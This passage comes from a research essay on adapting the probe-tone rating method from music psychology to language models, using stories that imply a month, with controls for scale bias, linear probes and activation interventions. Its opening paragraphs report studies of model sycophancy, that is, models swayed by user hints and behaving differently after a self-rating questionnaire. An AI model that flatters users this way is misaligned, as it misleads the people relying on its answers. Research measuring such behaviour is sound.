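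In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. Self-ratings of sycophancy stayed fairly consistent between the two conditions (.59, last column), but the behaviour did not. This suggests that having the questionnaire in the conversation changed how the models behaved afterwards, so the original correlation partly reflected the questionnaire's influence.

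Averages over tasks also hide large differences between models. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall link between self-ratings and behaviour in separate conversations. Personas made self-ratings more consistent across conversations but did not restore this link for any model.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) argues that models can learn to predict their own behaviour. Sycophancy caused difficulty here too, as the trained models were no better than others at predicting when a user's hints would sway them. They also failed to predict properties of long answers, perhaps because they could not simulate an entire answer before making the prediction.

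None of these studies had models rate items, but they still show when ratings predict anything. Specific questions worked best, and a probe-tone question is specific because it concerns one object in one scene. But specific questions about items can fail too. For example, GPT-4o's similarity ratings of numbers were a poor guide to its choice of a chemical concentration.

### What the gaps would do to a profile

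A profile made from token probabilities would mix how well an object fits with how common its name is. "Knife" is a more common word than "gavel", so it will tend to have a higher probability in most passages. Suppose that the log probability of item *i* after passage *c* is the sum of a part that never changes, *u*(*i*), and a part that depends on fit, *f<sub>c</sub>*(*i*):

$$\log P(i \mid c) = u(i) + f_c(i)$$

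If the parts are unrelated, and fit in a hospital is unrelated to fit in a kitchen, the two profiles will still have this correlation:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

If the fixed part varies nine times as much as fit does, the correlation is .9. A hospital passage would match the hospital template only slightly better than the kitchen one, and a little noise could reverse the order. Subtracting each item's average over many passages would remove the fixed part. Musical profiles don't have this problem, because no tone ranks high in every key.

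Probabilities would also favour whatever comes next. If the passage stops as a nurse reaches for a bandage, "bandage" may be very likely and every other hospital object unlikely. Asking about the whole scene should reduce this effect.

A small model might give nearly every object the same rating, or its answering habits might determine the small differences that remain. Template matching would still return a best match, even if the profile were almost entirely noise. Researchers should therefore check how much the ratings vary and how repeatable they are before asking which template fits best.

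The gap between ratings and free answers might not distort the profile, which could match the hospital template perfectly and still overstate how much the setting affects what the model writes. To check this, researchers could have the model continue the passage many times and count how often the continuation makes sense only in a hospital. Counting mentions of the twelve objects would be less informative, because most of them would rarely appear.

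The ratings and the continuations should come from separate copies of the passage. If the model had just rated a bandage 7 and a ladle 1, those ratings could make it more likely to continue the story in a hospital, much as the questionnaire changed the models' sycophancy. The ratings would then appear to predict a continuation they had helped to cause.

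## How could the experiment be run on a language model, and what would count as success?

The months of the year would make a better first experiment than the hospital scene, because nobody would have to choose the twelve objects or decide which settings to allow. There are exactly twelve months and they form a circle, so a single template could serve for all of them, as one major profile serves for twelve keys.

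The experiment would use short stories that imply a time of year without naming it. After each story, the model would rate from 1 to 7 how well each month fits, and the researcher would work out the month from the pattern of the twelve ratings.

One drawback of using months is that the items are also the possible answers, as in the earlier experiment with days of the week. A second round could replace the months with twelve seasonal objects, such as a snow shovel and a beach towel, but then somebody would have to choose the objects, which isn't necessary with months.

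### Months inside language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the months in order around a circle. To test whether models use such circles, they asked them calendar questions, such as which month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right, Mistral got 125, and GPT-2 got only 10, even though it also has the circle. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, moving the starting month to another month's place on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

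The model may not use the circle to do arithmetic, however. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the hidden state from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month. The circle was visible at the word "August" but not at the place and layer where the model did the addition. A researcher who finds a circle of months therefore still has to test whether the ratings depend on it.

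The prompts in both studies named a month. Other researchers have written prompts that only imply a time. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) contrasts a household that is "covering seasonal utility costs" with one that is "developing a tax-optimized estate plan", which implies a longer horizon. It also keeps the short-term and long-term prompts close in length, a precaution worth copying. The prompts in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) imply a year by mentioning an event, such as the release of a DeepSeek model in 2025. A model can solve those by recalling one fact, so most of the month stories should avoid festivals, which tie a single word to a single month.

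### One story and its profile

Here is a possible story, set in Leeds, in the north of England:

> The pumpkin on the neighbour's step had caved in, and nobody had moved it. Mara scraped frost off the windscreen before work. When she drove home, the street lamps had been on for an hour, and the last leaves had come off the beech.

The month is November. The pumpkin is a deliberate trap, because the word suggests October but a rotting pumpkin suggests a few weeks later.

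All the ratings that follow are invented. Suppose the template from earlier stories has a rating of 6.5 for the month of the story, 5.5 for the months on either side, 4.0 for those two steps away, 2.5 at three steps, 2.0 at four, and 1.5 at five and six. The researcher rotates this template to make one for each of the twelve months, then correlates the new profile with each, as in the search for a key.

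| Month | Invented rating | Correlation of the whole profile with this month's template |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.0 | .39 |
| February | 2.3 | −.02 |
| March | 1.8 | −.38 |
| April | 1.4 | −.63 |
| May | 1.2 | −.76 |
| June | 1.1 | −.74 |
| July | 1.2 | −.56 |
| August | 1.4 | −.18 |
| September | 2.7 | .33 |
| October | 6.0 | .79 |
| November | 5.8 | .96 |
| December | 4.5 | .78 |

October has the highest rating, but November is the best match because December and January are rated higher than September and August. A researcher who looked only at the top rating would have wrongly chosen October.

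Months are harder to tell apart than keys because neighbouring months correlate at .83 with this template, while C major and G major correlate at .59. Errors of one month will be common even if the method works, so the researcher should record how many months off each answer is, as well as how often the answer is exactly right.

### Adapting the precautions of 1982

Krumhansl and Kessler took four precautions to make their profiles stable. They kept the same context throughout a block of trials. They began each block in a different key from the last, with a few practice trials, to limit carry-over. They repeated every trial, both exactly and at another pitch level. They chose listeners with similar and fairly extensive musical backgrounds.

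Blocks are unnecessary with a model, because the researcher can present the story again for every rating. The story only has to have the same wording in all twelve conversations.

Carry-over is also easy to prevent by asking about each month in a fresh conversation that contains only the story and one question. Practice trials would be a mistake, since Konrad found that examples in a prompt shift later answers towards them. Rating all twelve months in one answer would also be risky. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that when a model scores several qualities in one answer, the order of the qualities changes the scores.

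Exact repeats are useful because a model's scores can change even when the prompt stays the same and randomness is turned off. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven models the same scoring task twice under these conditions. The two runs gave the same score for between 64% and 98% of the items, depending on the model and the task. To measure how much the wording matters, a researcher needs to compare the agreement between different wordings with the agreement between exact repeats.

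Changing the pitch level corresponds to writing stories for every month and checking whether their profiles have the same shape after rotation. The shapes may differ because December has unusually strong associations, and "March" and "May" are also ordinary words. If they differ much, the researcher should make a separate template for each month instead of rotating a single one.

The simplest counterpart to using similar listeners is to analyse each model separately and never average profiles across models. Llama-3.1-8B would be a sensible start because researchers have already studied how it represents months, but the experiment should also be run on a larger, newer open-weight model, since small models often handle rating questions badly.

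The researcher must also confirm which month each story implies. They could ask twenty people from the country in question to name the month, and keep the stories on which at least sixteen agree to within a month. The experiment needs 240 such stories, ten per month for making templates and ten per month for testing.

### From digits to a rating

The model's answer is a single digit, but the researcher can get more from the probabilities of all seven digits. Here are invented probabilities for two of the ratings above:

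| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Most likely digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | .05 | .20 | .45 | .30 | 6 | 6.0 |
| November | .10 | .25 | .40 | .25 | 6 | 5.8 |

Taking the most likely digit produces a tie. Sampling one digit for each month would put November above October 29% of the time. The expected value, which averages the digits weighted by their probabilities, preserves the small difference without sampling noise. The researcher also divides by the digits' total probability, in case the model gives some probability to other words.

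The digits' total probability needs checking, because the calculation would return a plausible number even if the model's most likely answer were "It depends" and the digits had only 5% of the probability between them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports that the digits always had at least 99.97% of the probability. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, they averaged 99.9% but fell to 72% in one case.

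Good evidence suggests that the expected value is a better choice than the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge which of two answers people would prefer. The expected value was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When models scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, both answers had the same most likely score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B.

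Martorell and Bianchi compared the methods on 32,000 ratings of mood. The most likely digit took only a few values. For happiness, the expected value correlated .44 with the linear probe after the question, compared with .35 for the most likely digit and .31 for a sampled digit.

The model should answer without reasoning in writing first, so that it can't name the month and work out the ratings from that. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, written reasoning also made the probabilities more concentrated. When models gave scores, the expected value was more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

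When a company doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, a researcher can sample many answers and average them. With the spread invented for November, the average of 20 samples would have a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the difference between October and November in the example.

### Biases in the scale

A model may favour certain numbers whatever they mean. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and converting the scores back. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 80.8% of the time when it was reversed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The two models had similar agreement on the reversed scale, but Gemma's had fallen about four times as much. Agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations of model and task, though often by little.

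Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the two directions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reversed rating *r′* becomes 8 − *r′*. To see what this achieves, suppose that the model's real assessment of a month is *q*, but that its answers move some fraction *w* of the way towards a favourite number *f*. The two ratings, after conversion, and their average are then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal scale:}\quad & (1-w)\,q + w f\\
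\text{reversed scale:}\quad & (1-w)\,q + w\,(8-f)\\
\text{average:}\quad & (1-w)\,q + 4w
\end{aligned}$$

The favourite number disappears, but a pull towards the middle of the scale remains. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found that models avoid extreme scores. The pull distorts the profile only if it is stronger for some months, such as those the model is unsure about, than for others.

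The order in which the prompt lists the scores also affects the ratings. Xu and colleagues showed six models a list of five scores with descriptions and rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased model would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first. The larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. When models scored several answers to the same question, changing the order of the scores changed which answer ranked highest in 15% to 41% of cases.

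Averaging over different orders mainly helped the models with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and five of them gave about 85% of the benefit of ten.

The length of the scale seems less important, as long as it has more than two points. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two-point scales did badly on opinion questions but that results were fairly stable from four points up. Xu and colleagues found that position bias in most models was strongest with two and nine options. Neither result is a reason to change the seven-point scale used in 1982.

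For the month stories, the prompt would describe only the ends of the scale ("fits poorly" and "fits well"). Two directions for the scale, two orders for mentioning its ends and three wordings of the question make twelve versions of the prompt. With 240 stories and twelve months, this gives 34,560 ratings. That is sixty times as many as each listener gave in 1982, but each rating requires only one digit.

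### What else could produce a good match

The twelve correlations in the table of months add up to zero, apart from rounding. They would for any profile, because over the twelve rotations each month takes every value in the template once. The best of the twelve is therefore above zero even for random ratings. To find out how high the best correlation gets by chance, the researcher can scramble the order of the months in the template, make twelve rotations of the scrambled version and match the stories again. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range that the real template's best correlation has to exceed.

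A more serious rival is word association. Karkada and colleagues showed that seasonal words are enough to put the months in a circle, so the word "frost" alone could produce a smooth, convincing profile. The researcher can measure this from how often each of the story's *N* words *w<sub>n</sub>* occurs near month *m<sub>i</sub>* in a large body of text:

$$o(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(w_n, m_i)}{P(w_n)\,P(m_i)}$$

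These twelve scores form their own profile, which in the example would probably peak in October because of the pumpkin. They can also replace the tone counts in the regression used for listeners' ratings, alongside the template for the intended month. Using the best-matching month's template instead would guarantee a good fit.

Word scores are a fairly crude baseline, and a trained classifier would be a stricter one. Singh and colleagues used one to re-examine a study in which models had to predict how they would resolve conflicts between their own knowledge and a false statement. On one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct category out of three 48% of the time. A simple classifier reached 57% using only the model's input vectors for two names from the prompt. A similar classifier could learn to predict months from the 120 template stories, using only the average of each story's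 word vectors.

The best control changes the month while keeping almost all the words the same. Suppose Mara scrapes frost off the windscreen and drives home in the dark, in a passage that doesn't mention a pumpkin or a beech. The month is probably December or January if she is in Leeds, and June or July if she is in Hobart, Tasmania. The profile should move by half a year when only the name of the city changes, much as the tones C and F♯ swap roles when the key changes from C major to F♯ major. If the model is only averaging word associations, the profile should move little, unless the city names have strong seasonal associations.

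The experimenter should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to name the month. *Time-R1* (2025) set models a similar task, inferring the month and year of a news event from its headline and abstract, and had its own model reason before answering. Here, a one-word answer would make the comparison with the ratings fairer. If naming the month is as accurate as matching the profile, the ratings have no practical advantage for these stories.

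The model might pick a month first and then base its ratings on the calendar. A story with two possible answers could reveal this. If the only clue is that day and night are the same length, March and September fit equally well, but a model that had already picked September would produce ratings with a single peak. An even blend of the two months' templates would have two peaks and correlate only .28 with each template, so a low best correlation can reflect real ambiguity rather than noise.

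Finally, the experimenter should run the same stories through a second model. If the second model's profiles predict the first model's ratings as well as the first model's own activations do, the ratings show how language models in general process the story. The ratings would then be enough to identify the month, but not to support claims about one model in particular.

### A test for each level of transfer

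The thresholds below are proposals, and their exact values matter less than choosing them before collecting the data.

To test whether profiles are repeatable, the researcher would split the twelve versions of the prompt in half, make a profile from each half and correlate the two. The median correlation over all stories should be at least .90. Krumhansl and Kessler found a correlation of .839 across pitch levels, which was good enough for keys but would be too low here. The profiles of neighbouring months correlate at .83, so if the two halves correlated at only .839, changing the wording would alter the profile about as much as moving the story by a month.

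For identification to succeed, the best-matching month should be within one month of the intended one in at least 80% of the 120 test stories, compared with 25% for random guessing. The margin of error at 80% is about seven percentage points, so the profiles should beat both the word scores and the trained classifier by clearly more than that. When two stories differ only in the city, the best match should move by five to seven months in at least 80% of pairs.

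To compare the profiles with the model's activations, the researcher would fit a circular linear probe, as Engels and colleagues did. It consists of a matrix *P* that turns the hidden state *h<sub>s</sub>* at the end of each template story *s* into a point as near as possible to the place of its month *m<sub>s</sub>* on a circle:

$$\min_P \sum_s \left\| P h_s - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi m_s}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi m_s}{12}\right)\right\|^2$$

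With 120 stories and 4,096 activations, the probe could fit the template stories perfectly by chance. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by first reducing the hidden states to the five directions in which they varied most. As a further check, a second probe trained on shuffled months should fail on new stories. Singh and colleagues shuffled their labels in the same way.

The important test is whether the profile's errors correlate with the linear probe's errors on the same stories. If the profile for a November story points to December, its error is +1. With 120 stories, a correlation above about .18 would be distinguishable from zero. Some of the correlation will come from the stories themselves, because an unusually cold November misleads every reader. The correlation should therefore remain after the researcher controls for the second model's errors. The hidden states should come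 from the end of the story, before the question can shift them.

The hardest test is to change the activations and leave the story as it is. Feucht and colleagues replaced only the part of a hidden state that lay in a chosen subspace (a small set of directions). If the columns of the matrix *R* are those directions and *μ*<sub>Feb</sub> is the average position of February stories within them, the new hidden state is:

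$$h' = h + R\left(\mu_{\mathrm{Feb}} - R^{\mathsf T}h\right)$$

The researcher would do this to every token of the November story at one layer and then collect the twelve ratings as before. If the ratings depend on this part of the hidden state, the whole profile should match the February template. The ratings for February and its neighbours should rise, and those for October, November and December should fall. October may stay a little too high because the pumpkin is still in the text.

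Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that the model may use a subspace other than the circle, which is the obvious candidate. They found theirs by searching for directions that changed the model's answer in the intended way, and eight directions were enough for calendar months. The researcher would do best to search for directions that change the month the model names, and then test them on the ratings. A search that used the ratings themselves would prove little, because it might only find a way to raise and lower digits.

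The changes should also target actual months, not points between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B behaves like seven separate states. When they moved a hidden state steadily round the circle at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Text that was uncertain between two days did not produce hidden states between them either. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found that probability moved smoothly from day to day, but at a layer near the output. Months may behave the same way as weekdays, though Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays.

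This test would succeed if the best match moved to within a month of February in at least half the stories, and in more stories than under any of 20 random changes of equal size. Ratings of something unrelated, such as how well twelve occupations fit Mara, should hardly change. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the words "frost" and "leaves" would remain in the prompt and the model's later layers could recompute the season from them.

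### A harder concept: fairness

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model understands by fairness. The story could describe a manager dividing a bonus among three employees. One worked the longest hours, another has a sick child, and the third was promised a share. The latent state would be the principle the model uses to judge the division.

There is no complete set of items to rate for a concept like fairness. The researcher might choose twelve statements, such as "everyone should get the same" and "promises come first", but could as easily have chosen twelve others. To check whether the conclusion depends on the selection, the researcher could write forty statements and repeat the analysis on many random draws of twelve. All forty would still reflect the researcher's own idea of what fairness involves.

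There is also no symmetry between principles, so each would need its own template, as hospitals and courtrooms would. Researchers intervening on the activations would have no rotated profile to use as a target.

The templates are the greatest difficulty, because people disagree about what is fair. Averaging the ratings of a large group would produce a stable template, but a different group could produce a different one. Narayanan compared the ratings that three experts and five people recruited online had given the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. Each group's average ratings were reliable (.79 for the experts and .83 for the others, on coherence), yet the two averages correlated only .01 to .07, depending on the quality being rated. The largest model tested correlated .55 with the experts and .04 with the other group, so the choice of group would determine whether the model looked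 fairly good or worthless.

The experts had also seen one another's scores before giving their final ratings, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. And the ratings were of the quality of summaries, on which people might agree more than they do on fairness. A model whose profile matched a fairness template would have rated the statements much as one group of people did, but it might not match a template from another group whose ratings were just as consistent.

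The researcher could ask more narrowly whether the model can follow somebody else's idea of fairness. Stories whose narrators openly judge by equality, need or effort would provide three templates, one for each principle. The researcher could then compare these with the model's ratings after a new story, in which the narrator only implies a principle, to see which one the model had picked up. This test has right answers, but it would not show whether the model has its own idea of fairness, or what that idea is.
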